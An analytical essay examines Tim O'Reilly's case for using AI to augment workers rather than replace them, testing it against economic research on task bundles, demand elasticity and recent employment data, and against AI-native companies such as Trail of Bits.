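# Tim O'Reilly on using AI to augment workers rather than replace them

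## The argument from 2016 to the book WTF?

Tim O'Reilly, a publisher and investor, founded O'Reilly Media, which teaches people to use new technologies, and popularized the terms "open source" and "Web 2.0". Since 2016 he has argued that businesses should use artificial intelligence to extend what their workers can do, and that those that use it only to cut payroll lack imagination. He made the case in essays and talks, then in the book *WTF?: What's the Future and Why It's Up to Us* (2017). He still writes on the subject, and published an article at O'Reilly Media in April 2026 on planning for a "jobless future".

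O'Reilly has a commercial interest in companies training workers rather than replacing them. His company began by writing technical manuals for hire and moved into books, conferences and an online learning platform. By 2017, he told The Future of Work Podcast, its most popular product was live online training for corporate and individual customers. An employer that keeps its staff and teaches them new tools is more likely to buy such training than one that dismisses them and has fewer people to train. In *Don't Replace People, Augment Them*, a chapter of the book, O'Reilly calls it "lazy thinking" when companies complain that they cannot hire the skills they need, and tells them to train their own people, which may be good advice despite his interest in it.

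### Augmentation and replacement

Augmentation means using technology to help a worker do more, better or new work. Replacement means using it to do work that a person did before, so that a firm employs fewer people for the same output. In *A Conversation with Tim O'Reilly*, a 2017 interview on the podcast Voices in AI, O'Reilly called a bulldozer operator a physically augmented ditch digger. An Uber driver is cognitively augmented, because the phone's map supplies knowledge of the city that taxi drivers once gained only through long experience.

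The bulldozer also shows why nobody can sort machines into those that augment workers and those that replace them. One operator digs as much as a whole gang with shovels. If the town wants the same length of ditch as before, most of the gang loses its work, but some may keep theirs if the town responds to cheaper digging by laying sewers it could not afford before. The same machine can augment one worker and replace his colleagues, and how many lose their work depends on how much more digging people will buy.

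O'Reilly calls the better outcome "doing more," which means putting productivity gains into new products, customers and problems instead of cutting payroll. He cites Amazon, which hired heavily while it added warehouse robots. As an example of the opposite, he describes an AI pioneer who told him he had invested in a company that he estimated would eliminate 30 percent of call-center jobs. O'Reilly asked whether the man had ever used a call center and been happy with the service and, if not, why AI shouldn't be used to improve it.

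Automating a task also differs from eliminating a job. A bookkeeper enters invoices, chases late payers and explains the accounts to the owner. Software that enters the invoices automates only one of these tasks. But if ten bookkeepers each lose a third of their tasks, the firm can manage with seven, so jobs can disappear even though no machine does anyone's whole job.

### The 2016 essay and the White House talk

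In *Don’t replace people. Augment them*, O'Reilly (2016) started from the distinction between tasks and jobs. He was answering a *McKinsey Quarterly* article by Michael Chui, James Manyika and Mehdi Miremadi, who expected automation to eliminate very few whole occupations within a decade but to affect some portion of almost every job. They weighed four factors: whether a machine can do the activity, the supply of and demand for labor, whether the savings justify the cost, and benefits beyond labor savings, such as higher output and fewer errors. They noted that these further benefits are often larger than the savings on labor.

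O'Reilly agreed with them but thought they had not gone far enough. He thought the key question was what new technology will let people do that they could not do before. His objection has some force, because a comparison of a machine with a person has to start from an activity that somebody already performs, so it cannot include the jobs in a service that nobody offers yet.

O'Reilly's first example was his own laser eye surgery. He had worn strong glasses for more than forty years and was legally blind without them. Technicians mapped his corneas, the surgeon lifted a flap from the surface, and a laser reshaped the layers beneath. Apart from handling the flap, the surgeon clamped his eyes open, held his head, reassured him and told him to keep looking at a red light. If his eyes had drifted, the laser would have stopped automatically. No surgeon could have done this unaided, so the operation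 fits the definition of augmentation. But the machine did most of the delicate work, and O'Reilly does not ask how many surgeons such a clinic needs.

O'Reilly used Uber as both a model and a warning. Taxi companies had already put connected devices in their cabs, but passengers got only a card reader and a small screen showing advertisements. Uber's founders realized that people now carried phones that could track their location, and they redesigned the process of summoning a car around that fact. Then the company began to talk about self-driving cars and, O'Reilly wrote, "lost the plot", because it spoke only of cutting costs and eliminating drivers. He wanted it to talk about the flu shots it had been delivering experimentally since 2014, as he thought cheaper transport would make many other jobs available on demand too. Drivers would still lose their work, and the new jobs would go to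 the people who provide those services, such as giving the injections.

A clearer example is Zipline, a start-up that was preparing to deliver blood by drone to Rwandan clinics that lacked good roads. Bleeding after childbirth was a leading cause of death in the country. According to O'Reilly, nobody could have provided this service before, so the drones would not replace any workers.

None of the three examples shows hiring on a large scale. For that, O'Reilly relied on the economic historian Louis Hyman, who described how the US government put idle capital into aerospace, aluminum and synthetic rubber in the 1930s and 1940s. Hyman said that aerospace employed fewer people than candy making before 1939, and that after the war it was four times the size of the prewar car industry. This is the essay's best evidence that new technology can employ millions, but the money came from a government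 that was preparing for war and then fighting it. O'Reilly asked whether the country could make such bold moves without a crisis, though he addressed his closing appeal to entrepreneurs and technologists.

That October, in a talk at the White House Frontiers Conference in Pittsburgh, he gave more weight to politics. The July essay had presented the Luddites, the English weavers who smashed machine looms in 1811, as people who could not foresee the wonders to come. In the talk, which he published as *What will AI make possible that’s impossible today?* (2016), O'Reilly granted that they "were right to be afraid". Machines replaced their labor, and the decades ahead were grim. He argued that their descendants prospered because of choices societies made, and he quoted the labor organizer David Rolf as saying, "God did not make an auto worker a good job!" Victorian England gave up child labor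 and shortened working hours, and the postwar United States shared its productivity gains more widely and invested in roads, power, research and education.

The concession weakens the argument somewhat. A weaver who was thirty in 1811 gained little from the work his grandchildren found, and a person who loses a job to AI is in the same position.

The talk also included the line O'Reilly has relied on most, from the technology investor Nick Hanauer: "We won't run out of work till we run out of problems." A month earlier, O'Reilly had given a keynote with a bolder title, *Why we'll never run out of jobs* (2016). In the book, he distinguished work from jobs.

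### The argument of WTF?

In the essay, O'Reilly had blamed a failure of imagination and will. In *WTF?* he offers a reason why so many firms fail in the same way. He borrows the term "fitness function", which means the measure a program is designed to maximize, such as the relevance of Google's search results. In the chapter *Our Skynet Moment*, he argues that economies have such targets too. Drawing on the political economist Mark Blyth, he writes that Western governments aimed at full employment after the Second World War and at low inflation from the 1970s. Companies, meanwhile, came to manage themselves for their share price. He likens the financial markets to a rogue AI, and admitted in a January 2018 essay, *What'd I miss?*, that this was "an extravagant claim". In the chapter *Supermoney*, he argues more plainly that firms use technology to cut costs because the legal and financial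 system requires it, and that people could change that system.

In *Rewriting the Rules*, another chapter, he states the rule he thinks has failed: "Human labor should be eliminated as a cost whenever possible." Following it is supposed to raise profits and benefit investors, with the gains trickling down to everyone else. His main example is Carrier, an air-conditioning manufacturer that planned to close its Indianapolis factory and move 1,400 jobs to Mexico. Its parent company, United Technologies, said the cuts were necessary for competitiveness and "shareholder value creation". Investors expected earnings per share to rise 17 percent in two years while sales rose 8 percent, and the company had just committed $12 billion to buying back its own stock. O'Reilly reasons that a business with that much spare cash was cutting jobs to raise its share price.

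O'Reilly is probably right about the pressure from investors. But a rich firm can still lose customers to a rival with cheaper labor, and Carrier was moving its jobs to other people, not to machines. The case is evidence about what investors reward, but not about what Carrier could have made or sold if it had given its Indianapolis workers better technology.

In the closing chapter, *Work on Stuff That Matters*, O'Reilly argues instead that firms should create more value than they capture, so that customers, suppliers and the wider public gain more from a business than its owners keep. He wants companies to measure this and cites early attempts. Google's economists estimated that it had added $165 billion to its customers' economic activity in the United States in 2015, almost five times its own revenue there. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter had collected roughly $250 million in fees over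 its lifetime, and a study it commissioned credited it with $5.3 billion in funded projects and about 29,000 full-time jobs.

Companies have an obvious reason to like large numbers of this kind. A more relevant problem is that value created for others may not become wages. An advertiser that sells more through Google, for example, can keep the whole gain as profit. Only the Kickstarter study counts jobs.

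O'Reilly acknowledges that the principle is also hard to follow when a company has outside owners. Etsy, the marketplace for handmade goods, was a B corp, which O'Reilly describes as a company that certifies to its investors that it considers more than shareholder value but has no legal duty to do so. Two years after it went public, investors angry at its results forced out its chief executive. O'Reilly kept his own company private partly to avoid such pressure, but managers of a listed company do not have that option. He therefore also makes proposals on tax and incomes that would change the incentives.

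### Three claims in one

Martin Ford argues that AI will take over more and more jobs, including knowledge work. In a debate with him, O'Reilly argued that eliminating human jobs is a choice, because there is plenty of work for both people and machines. That position, like Hanauer's line, depends on three separate claims: unmet needs are endless, someone will pay to meet them, and employers will hire people to do the work.

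History strongly supports the claim about needs. The weavers' descendants own more clothes than the kings of 1811 did, and they still want things. It is also hard to imagine running out of work to do. In his chapter on John Maynard Keynes, which O'Reilly Media has put online, O'Reilly lists what remains undone: new energy systems, defenses against infectious disease, clean water, rebuilding cities, and caring for a growing number of old people.

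Payment is less certain. O'Reilly quotes Keynes on "the enormous anomaly of unemployment in a world full of wants", which describes an economy where people had plain needs but too little was spent on meeting them. O'Reilly's own example is care. Families need a great deal of it, and he complains that society expects people to provide it free or for very low pay. Technology can help by lowering the price. Honor, a home-care company, uses on-demand scheduling to sell customers only as much care as they need, and its founder told O'Reilly that this let some people afford care for the first time. When the person in need has no money, a government, an insurer or a charity still has to pay.

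The claim about hiring is the weakest, and O'Reilly is inconsistent about it. In the introduction, *The WTF? Economy*, he writes that technology "kills professions, but does not kill jobs". In the Keynes chapter, he notes that Hanauer promised work, not jobs, and concedes that companies may be unable or unwilling to offer jobs while work "goes begging". Managers hesitate to hire until they are sure of demand, and the stock market often rewards them more for cutting staff than for getting the work done.

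O'Reilly does have evidence of hiring. Caring occupations made up 1.1 percent of employment in the British census of 1871 and 12.2 percent in 2011, according to the consulting firm Deloitte, and the number of teaching assistants rose nearly sevenfold between 1992 and 2014. Taxes pay for many of these jobs. He also retells the story of Dorothy Vaughan from the film *Hidden Figures*, though he calls the film's version romanticized. Vaughan supervised a group of Black women who did calculations by hand for the American space program, and when an IBM computer arrived, she taught herself and her staff to program it. Her employer was also the government, which was racing to reach the moon.

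The cotton mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, come closest to the case O'Reilly needs, because private owners installed the machines and hired people to run them. He summarizes research by the economist James Bessen, who found that in the 1840s a mill worker needed about a year of training to become fully productive, as much as a hand weaver. The owners had to invest in people because the looms did not work without them. The mills still took decades to build a stable, trained workforce, and wages improved only as the new skills spread.

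The historical cases share that dependence on people, but a new technology need not, as one of O'Reilly's own examples shows. Josh Browder, a young British programmer, spent a few hours writing software to contest a parking ticket and turned it into a service, DoNotPay, which by O'Reilly's count had cleared more than 160,000 tickets. Hiring a lawyer for such a small matter had cost too much to be worthwhile, so the service met a new need without creating a matching amount of work for lawyers.

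O'Reilly allowed that machines might eventually do most new work too. The closing chapter sketches four scenarios along two axes: whether technology destroys jobs faster than it enables new kinds of work, and whether the gains go to the owners of the machines or to everyone. He thinks a good society is possible even if machines do all the work, as long as everyone shares in what the machines produce. People could then no longer count on being hired, and their living would depend on how the gains were divided.

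## Whether there will be enough work for people

O'Reilly returned to the question in April 2026 with the essay *Scenario Planning for AI and the "Jobless Future"*. The evidence at the time was mixed. A Stanford study had found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was down nearly 20 percent from its peak, while the investment company Vanguard found jobs and wages growing faster in the 100 occupations most exposed to AI than in the rest of the labor market. O'Reilly thought it was too early to know who was right, and that neither prediction was much help to someone deciding what to do now. He therefore turned to scenario planning, in which a planner chooses two big uncertainties, crosses them to get four possible futures, and looks for actions that make sense in all of them.

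### Four futures

O'Reilly describes possible futures along two axes. The first is the scale of AI's impact, which combines how capable AI becomes with how fast the economy reorganizes around it. The second is whether companies use AI mainly to do existing work more efficiently or to do more. If change is gradual and companies do more, he expects an "Augmentation Economy", in which a nurse practitioner with AI diagnostic tools might give care that once required a specialist. If change is gradual and companies mainly pursue efficiency, he expects a "Slow Squeeze", in which there are slightly fewer entry-level jobs each year but nothing that looks like a crisis.

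If change is rapid and companies use AI only to cut costs, the result is what O'Reilly calls a "Displacement Crisis", and he counts the layoffs at the payments company Block as an early sign of one. If companies use AI to do more, rapid change leads instead to a "Great Transformation" with new industries. He expects even this transformation to be brutal, because the people who lose jobs will not be the ones who get the new ones. He cites a Brookings estimate that 6.1 million American workers are highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt, 86 percent of them women in clerical and administrative work.

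O'Reilly's scenarios in *WTF?* left open whether new work would keep pace with the jobs lost. In the 2026 essay, he asks what companies intend to do with AI and largely assumes that people will have work if companies do more, an assumption his critics dispute.

O'Reilly writes that there are economic arguments for why the jobless future, one of the four, "is just not going to happen". He takes the main arguments from two pieces of recent research.

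### Task bundles and the demand for what workers make

Employers pay for whole jobs, and a machine that can do one task may be hard to use without the person who does the rest. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) model a job with two tasks. AI can help a worker with one of them, or do it alone and leave the other to the worker. In a weak bundle, the tasks are easy to separate, so AI does one and the human job narrows. In a strong bundle, the tasks can't be reassigned separately, so AI improves the work and the person stays.

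Notes on a talk published by Princeton list three things that can hold a bundle of tasks together: the need to synchronize actions, knowledge from one task that helps with another, and results that can only be measured jointly. The notes give the example of radiologists, who talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide the hard cases besides reading scans. Radiology is now among the best-paid specialties and is hiring at record levels, although the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that machines would displace radiologists.

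Partial automation can even make the remaining worker more valuable. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in the newsletter of the University of Chicago economist Alex Imas, explains this with a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb that multiplies the quality of each task in a job to get the value of its output. If a worker splits the day evenly between two tasks and a machine takes over one, the worker can spend the whole day on the other and, in the model, do it twice as well. Output then rises as long as the machine does its task more than half as well as the worker did.

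The model also implies that jobs with few tasks are the most exposed. A trucking company that automates driving has automated most of a long-haul driver's job, while a consultancy that automates making slides still needs the consultant. A reader commenting on the essay adds that workers in jobs with many tasks may become steadily more valuable until only one task is left, and then suddenly lose their jobs.

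Whether more productive workers keep their jobs also depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Economists measure this as the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent. Demand is called elastic when that number is above one and inelastic when it is below one.

Suppose an accounting firm prepares 1,000 sets of accounts a year at ten hours each, or 10,000 hours in all. AI then doubles output per hour, and the price halves. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, sales rise to 2.83 times their old level, or about 2,830 sets. At five hours each, these take about 14,100 hours, 1.41 times the old total. If the elasticity is 0.5, sales rise to only 1.41 times their old level, and hours fall to about 7,100, or 0.71 of the old total. In general, these changes multiply sales by 2^e and hours by 2^(e−1), where e is the elasticity,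 so hours stay the same when the elasticity is exactly one.

The example assumes that the firm passes the whole saving on to customers. If it keeps half as profit, the price falls by only a quarter. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise to only 1.54 times their earlier level and total hours fall to 0.77 of theirs, so people lose work although demand is elastic. The same happens if wages are only half of the firm's costs, because halving them lowers the total by only a quarter. The example also assumes that the elasticity stays the same as the price falls, and that every additional set of accounts still needs five hours of a person's time.

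Garicano and colleagues find that AI starts to replace workers in weak bundles once demand is inelastic enough. O'Reilly takes this to mean that companies reach that point quickly if they only make the same things more cheaply, and can delay it by finding new things to do. The second point is his own addition, because elasticity describes how customers respond to a lower price for an existing product, and a new product needs its own customers.

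O'Reilly's example is Devoted Health, an insurer for older Americans that he says has a "1,000x mission". If AI made its staff 100 times as productive while the business grew a thousandfold, it would need ten times as many staff. The arithmetic is correct, but a company's ambition doesn't show that anyone will pay for a thousand times as much.

### The relational sector

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas offers a reason to expect demand for human work even if machines can make every ordinary product. He starts from American farming, which employed about 40 percent of the workforce in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today. Food became cheap, but people could eat only so much, so they spent their rising incomes on manufactured goods and then services. He cites an estimate by Danial Lashkari, Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri that rising incomes account for over 75 percent of such shifts between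 sectors, and changes in relative prices account for the rest.

He expects the next shift to favor what he calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them, such as teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and craft work. In his experiments with Kristof Madarasz, people would pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others would be excluded from it. With Graelin Mandel, he found that people valued a human-made art print 44 percent more when it was the only copy, but an AI-generated print only 21 percent more. Buyers seemed to assume that an AI image could always be reproduced.

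The experiments support his account of art and luxury goods better than his account of care. Patients may value a nurse's presence, but nurses spend much of their day on records, medication and monitoring, and nobody has shown that patients would pay extra for a person to do those tasks. Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans in the relational sector, but that figure covers whole industries and shows little about how much of the work customers want a human to do.

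Imas is also more cautious than O'Reilly, who uses the essay to help rule out a jobless future. Imas limits his claim to rich countries and accepts that labor's share of all income may fall while the relational sector grows.

In a reply under the essay, a commenter who is evidently the economist Philip Trammell raises a more basic problem. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people today are hundreds of times richer than people were then, yet they spend almost none of their income on performers. The commenter explains that inventors kept producing new things to buy that needed no human touch, and says AI will speed up invention.

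This is especially awkward for O'Reilly because he wants companies to use AI to make products that never existed before, and those products will compete with teachers, therapists and craft workers for the same money.

### Growth without jobs

Critics often accuse people who worry about automation of the "lump of labor fallacy", the belief that there is a fixed amount of work. In *The Magic Employment Fallacy*, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger accepts that the amount isn't fixed but denies that growth must therefore create enough jobs. He asks the reader to imagine the replicator from *Star Trek*, which can make anything without human help. People would think of new things to make and would need many more replicators, but replicators would make those too, so the economy could grow enormously without creating jobs. Growth has always brought jobs in the past, but Wenger argues that this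 proves little, and that technology entrepreneurs should know this best because they make their living from things that have never worked before.

The accounting example assumes that each set of accounts needs five hours of human time. If Wenger's machine reduces that to zero, no elasticity is high enough to save the jobs. The same problem partly applies to O'Reilly's main example of doing more. He praises Insilico Medicine for using AI to design a drug in a fraction of the usual time, and says this does not replace a human job because nobody was doing the work before. That may be true, but AI did much of the new work. People still have to test the drug and treat the patients, at least for now.

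Wenger does not say when machines will come close to a replicator. He makes an exception for jobs in which customers want something because a person made it, which he calls "human qua human" jobs, after the legal scholar Yochai Benkler. This category is close to Imas's relational sector. Wenger can imagine a good society built on such work, but he thinks getting there will be hard.

In *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objects to a proposal to build AI that makes human skills more valuable. His objection applies long before machines can do everything. He argues that a technology's effect on the value of skills depends on the economy, because the same tool can raise or lower the demand for workers depending on how much more people buy when prices fall. Fertilizer made each farmer more productive without automating any of their tasks, but farms needed fewer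 workers because people did not eat much more food when it became cheaper.

He also retells David Oks's account of bank tellers. Cash machines took over a central part of the tellers' job, but they increased the demand for branches and so helped teller employment. The jobs went later, when the iPhone, which was not designed to imitate a teller, let customers bank without visiting a branch.

Much of this agrees with O'Reilly, who ends his essay by saying that AI will augment people as long as there is unmet demand. He and Tadepalli disagree about who controls the outcome. O'Reilly writes that a company chooses one of the better futures whenever it uses AI to do something that was previously impossible. But the iPhone is a clear example of doing something new, and it still put bank tellers out of work. It also made Uber possible, which created a lot of paid driving work. Apple did not control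 how many jobs the phone would create or destroy in other industries. O'Reilly's advice may therefore be sound for a single company and still not ensure that there will be enough work overall.

### How fast it could happen

O'Reilly thinks that deployment is holding AI back more than capability is. This is close to the central point of the "AI as normal technology" camp, though he does not formally join it and mentions it only as one side of a possible axis. Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, explains that "normal" still means as transformative as the industrial revolution. He argues that businesses take time to adapt to a powerful technology, and that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He makes an exception for a future break with the past, such as AI systems that rapidly improve themselves.

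Meanwhile, AI capability is growing very fast. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. That length was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that it was up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year.

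Narayanan can accept these numbers, because they measure what models can do, not what employers have reorganized to use. But they mean there is less time to adapt. O'Reilly also combines capability and adoption in one axis, which hides the possibility that should perhaps worry planners most, in which capability advances quickly for years while employment barely changes, and then many employers catch up at once.

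### What the employment records show

The best American evidence comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at companies that use the payroll firm ADP, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks AI could affect. They found no sign of widespread job losses. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth rose by 4 percent.

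Young workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent below where it would have been had it kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. The gap arose mainly because companies hired fewer young people for these jobs, not because more young people left or lost them.

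Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a difference between automating and augmenting uses, though they now call the second kind "complementary". They rely on Anthropic's classification of what people ask its model Claude to do. For the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on the automation measure. Augmenting uses were associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. More recent usage data give the same result for automation, but mixed results for augmentation when occupations are simply ranked by it. These findings give O'Reilly's distinction some support against Tadepalli, at least in the short run. However, the classification describes how people use one company's chatbot and does not show what their employers intended.

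AI may not be the cause of the employment gap among young workers. When the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI shrinks from about 18 percentage points to 9, and the remaining estimate is imprecise. The groups had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. In a summary of the results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is responsible.

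The labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards offers another explanation in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*. She argues that hiring weakened after the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in 2022. Employers with many applicants can ask for experience, which young people lack. She thinks this explains almost everything about the youth job market, with AI accounting for some of it. Her account plausibly explains why young people in general are struggling, but it explains less well why employment grew for those in jobs less exposed to AI, or why the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

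*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) identifies which workers used AI, information missing from the American payroll data. In late 2024, the researchers surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark, across 11 exposed occupations, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared people who had adopted chatbots with similar people who had not, before and after the tools arrived. Average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. Employment of young people in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others.

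That counts against the simplest explanation, in which a firm buys AI and stops hiring juniors. It does not rule out that firms hire less because they expect AI to improve, or because they lose business to a rival that uses it. The records also end in December 2024, when models could manage only short tasks by METR's measure. O'Reilly can take some encouragement from the 85 percent of users who spent the time they saved on other tasks. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with 8 percent elsewhere.

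A third kind of evidence compares employment with its earlier trend. In November 2026, the Axios article *1m+ missing jobs* reported on a study by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, which estimated that white-collar employment in the United States was 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend. White-collar jobs had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million. The researchers attributed the gap to people never being hired and named AI as a possible cause.

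Such estimates depend heavily on which past trend is extended. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon extended the 2015 to 2019 growth rate for finance, information and business services, 1.9 percent a year, through 2026 and found a gap twice as large. The Burning Glass Institute's February 2026 *Axios Macro* summary also cited companies' excessive hiring during the pandemic as a cause. These gaps are a reason for concern, but we can't infer from them how many people AI has replaced.

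### Software as the test case

If O'Reilly is right anywhere, it should be in software, because programmers adopted AI early and businesses have always wanted more software than they could afford. He titled another April 2026 article *The World Needs More Software Engineers*. In the scenario essay, he describes a programmer who once wrote 100 lines of code a day and now ships features that used to take a team. He also argues that a great engineer gets more out of AI than a beginner.

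The pattern so far fits the theory of task bundles better than it fits a general shortage of engineers. Peter Coy, in *May Your Job Be Messy*, reports Garicano's view that AI can already take over writing a function in a well-specified program. Experienced engineers also decide what to build and whether it works, and those tasks are harder to separate. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows how this bundling can protect a senior job while eliminating the job of the less expert worker who used to do the automated task. The Stanford figures O'Reilly cites show a similar pattern, with employment falling among the youngest developers and holding up among those over 26.

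Edwards warns against drawing broad conclusions from the technology industry, which has long had high turnover. But she says the industry used to dismiss older workers and hire young people who knew the newest programming language. If AI were only the latest such tool, young workers should be gaining. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap when they exclude computer occupations and technology firms, so it is not limited to software.

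O'Reilly cites engineers who run AI agents continuously and use enormous amounts of computing as a sign of growing demand. He thinks they are experimenting more and becoming more ambitious, but concedes that it is unclear how much of the output has real value. Their heavy use shows that they want AI, but not that more engineers are needed. For that, O'Reilly would need evidence that customers are buying so much more software that the people making it work more hours in total.

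### The data that would settle it

Nobody yet has good figures on this. Humlum and Vestergaard had company revenues only up to 2022, so they could not tell whether the firms that adopted chatbots went on to sell more. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) notes that there is little direct evidence on how AI changes the division of tasks within real projects. Even layoffs are hard to count. O'Reilly mentions a University of Pittsburgh researcher who has been phoning state unemployment offices one by one because federal statistics lack the detail he needs.

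To test this properly in software, researchers would need to record the price of comparable projects, the number sold, and the paid human hours in each, separately for junior and senior staff, before and after a firm adopts AI. For O'Reilly to be right, the number of projects sold must grow faster than the hours per project shrink. If sales rise sharply and total hours still fall, Wenger is right about software. Researchers would also have to follow customers and competitors, because a firm that expands may be taking work from others, as the iPhone did from bank branches. They would need several years of data, since a company can stop hiring juniors today and not learn until much later whether it needed them as future senior engineers.

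## Whether companies do better by expanding than by cutting staff

O'Reilly also tells companies that expanding is in their own interest, whatever happens to overall employment. In *AI First Puts Humans First*, published by O'Reilly Media in May 2025, he predicted that firms that use AI simply to cut costs and replace workers will lose out to firms that use it to extend what they can do. He had been using the phrase "AI first" with his own staff for a way of designing products, and was dismayed to learn that it now meant replacing people in press coverage. He called that idea wrong "both morally and practically".

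O'Reilly's more ambitious claim is the practical one, that companies do better by expanding than by cutting staff. If he is right, companies that cut will lose customers to companies that expand, and nobody has to appeal to a manager's conscience. But he also thinks many managers are making the wrong choice. In an interview with Big Think, he blamed job losses on the decisions of the people deploying AI rather than on AI itself. He also blamed venture capitalists who trade companies for a profit instead of building them up, and said the market would "eventually" reward businesses that improve their customers' lives. How well the practical claim holds up depends largely on how long that takes.

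### When expansion pays

Suppose a company has sales of $150 million, a payroll of $100 million and no other costs, so it earns $50 million. AI lets 60 people do what 100 did. If the company dismisses the other 40, its payroll falls to $60 million and its profit rises to $90 million almost at once. If it keeps everyone, it can produce two-thirds more, but it needs sales of $190 million, 27 percent more than before, to earn the same $90 million. If it sells all of the extra output at the old price, it earns $150 million.

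Expansion can therefore be far more profitable than cutting staff, but it depends on uncertain extra sales, while the payroll savings from cuts are nearly certain. A manager who doubts that customers will buy 27 percent more has a sound business reason to cut staff.

The company that cuts staff can also compete on price, since it could lower its prices by up to 27 percent and still earn its original $50 million. A rival that kept its staff would have to offer something customers want more than a discount, and only some customers will pay for a better product rather than take the old one for less. A company can also expand in O'Reilly's sense while putting its workers out of a job, if it dismisses the people who make its old product and hires different people, or fewer, to make a new one.

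O'Reilly draws on Clayton Christensen, the business scholar who studied how established companies lose to newcomers. As O'Reilly retells it, the leaders of the electronics company RCA considered the transistor but thought it wasn't good enough for their existing customers. Sony created a new market by putting it into portable devices, where its lower quality compared with vacuum tubes did not matter. This is a good argument for looking for new markets, but RCA's mistake was in its choice of products, and it could have made portable radios with a larger or a smaller payroll.

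### AI native

O'Reilly calls the better approach "AI native", which means redesigning a product or process around what AI makes possible. He compares it to "mobile first", the rule companies adopted when their customers moved to smartphones. Many had first squeezed desktop software onto a small screen, and they lost out to companies such as Apple that treated the phone as a main way of using a system. O'Reilly thinks a company that uses AI only to do its old work faster is repeating that mistake. It might save money, but it will "utterly fail to surprise and delight" its customers.

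His example is testing what people have learned. Corporate customers want proof that their employees have gained a skill, and training companies have mostly relied on multiple-choice questions, which test skills poorly. AI could write more of these questions for less money, but O'Reilly would rather have it assess code a programmer has already written, or watch someone work through an exercise and record which parts they did quickly and which they had to research. He also tells his designers to try the conversation with the AI before they draw any screens, since the conversation may lead them to a different screen. He warns them that "AI native" does not mean "AI only", because every application still needs ordinary software and a lot of testing and security work.

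By 2026 he was applying the term to whole companies. He gave a keynote on the subject at the Ai4 conference and published it in September as *How to Get from AI-Assisted to AI Native* (2026). The two terms in the title are the lowest and highest levels of AI use described by Dan Guido, who runs the security firm Trail of Bits. O'Reilly's company now follows Guido's method. O'Reilly Radar's *AI as an Enterprise Operating System* describes the levels. In an AI-assisted company, people use a chatbot to draft emails and otherwise work as before. In what Guido calls an AI-augmented company, AI might do the first review of a piece of code and a person the second. An AI-native company has redesigned all its work on the assumption that AI will take part in it.

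Guido found this hard. When he announced the plan, he estimated that about 5 percent of his staff supported him. He made AI skills part of a published career ladder, held a hackathon every two months, and gave everyone a safe place to run AI agents. Guido writes in *How we made Trail of Bits AI-native (so far)* that auditors with AI now find 200 bugs a week on suitable projects. The firm's technical editors built tools to do their line editing and now advise colleagues on how to present a story to a particular audience. The firm, which has about 130 employees, also created a job managing its library of instructions for AI agents. Some people who refused to use AI left.

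Trail of Bits is probably the best small example of what O'Reilly recommends. The editors kept their jobs after a machine took over a central task, and customers get more thorough audits. But the number of bugs found doesn't measure how many more audits the firm has sold. A security company is also unusually well placed to expand, because AI helps attackers too and so gives its customers more to worry about.

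### O'Reilly's own company

O'Reilly has tried to follow his own advice. His company used to publish mainly in English and paid for translations of only its most popular titles into the most commercially useful languages. It now uses AI to translate everything into dozens of languages. O'Reilly admits that the results are worse than human-edited translations, but says they are better than none. If nobody was going to translate a book into Thai, for example, using AI to do it takes no work from translators. The effect on translators is less clear for the popular titles, where AI could also replace the people the company used to pay.

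The company also uses AI to make quizzes, summaries and audio versions of its books. Editors, instructional designers, authors and trainers help shape and check these products, and authors receive royalties on them. In *Grappling with the Bitter Lesson*, a talk on his company's experience, O'Reilly (2025) explained why the royalties are hard to set. A subscriber who reads an AI summary may not read the book. If so, the author loses income that the old system would have paid. O'Reilly thinks the royalty on a summary should be higher when it replaces the book. He also has a business reason to pay it, because authors who earn nothing will stop writing the books he sells.

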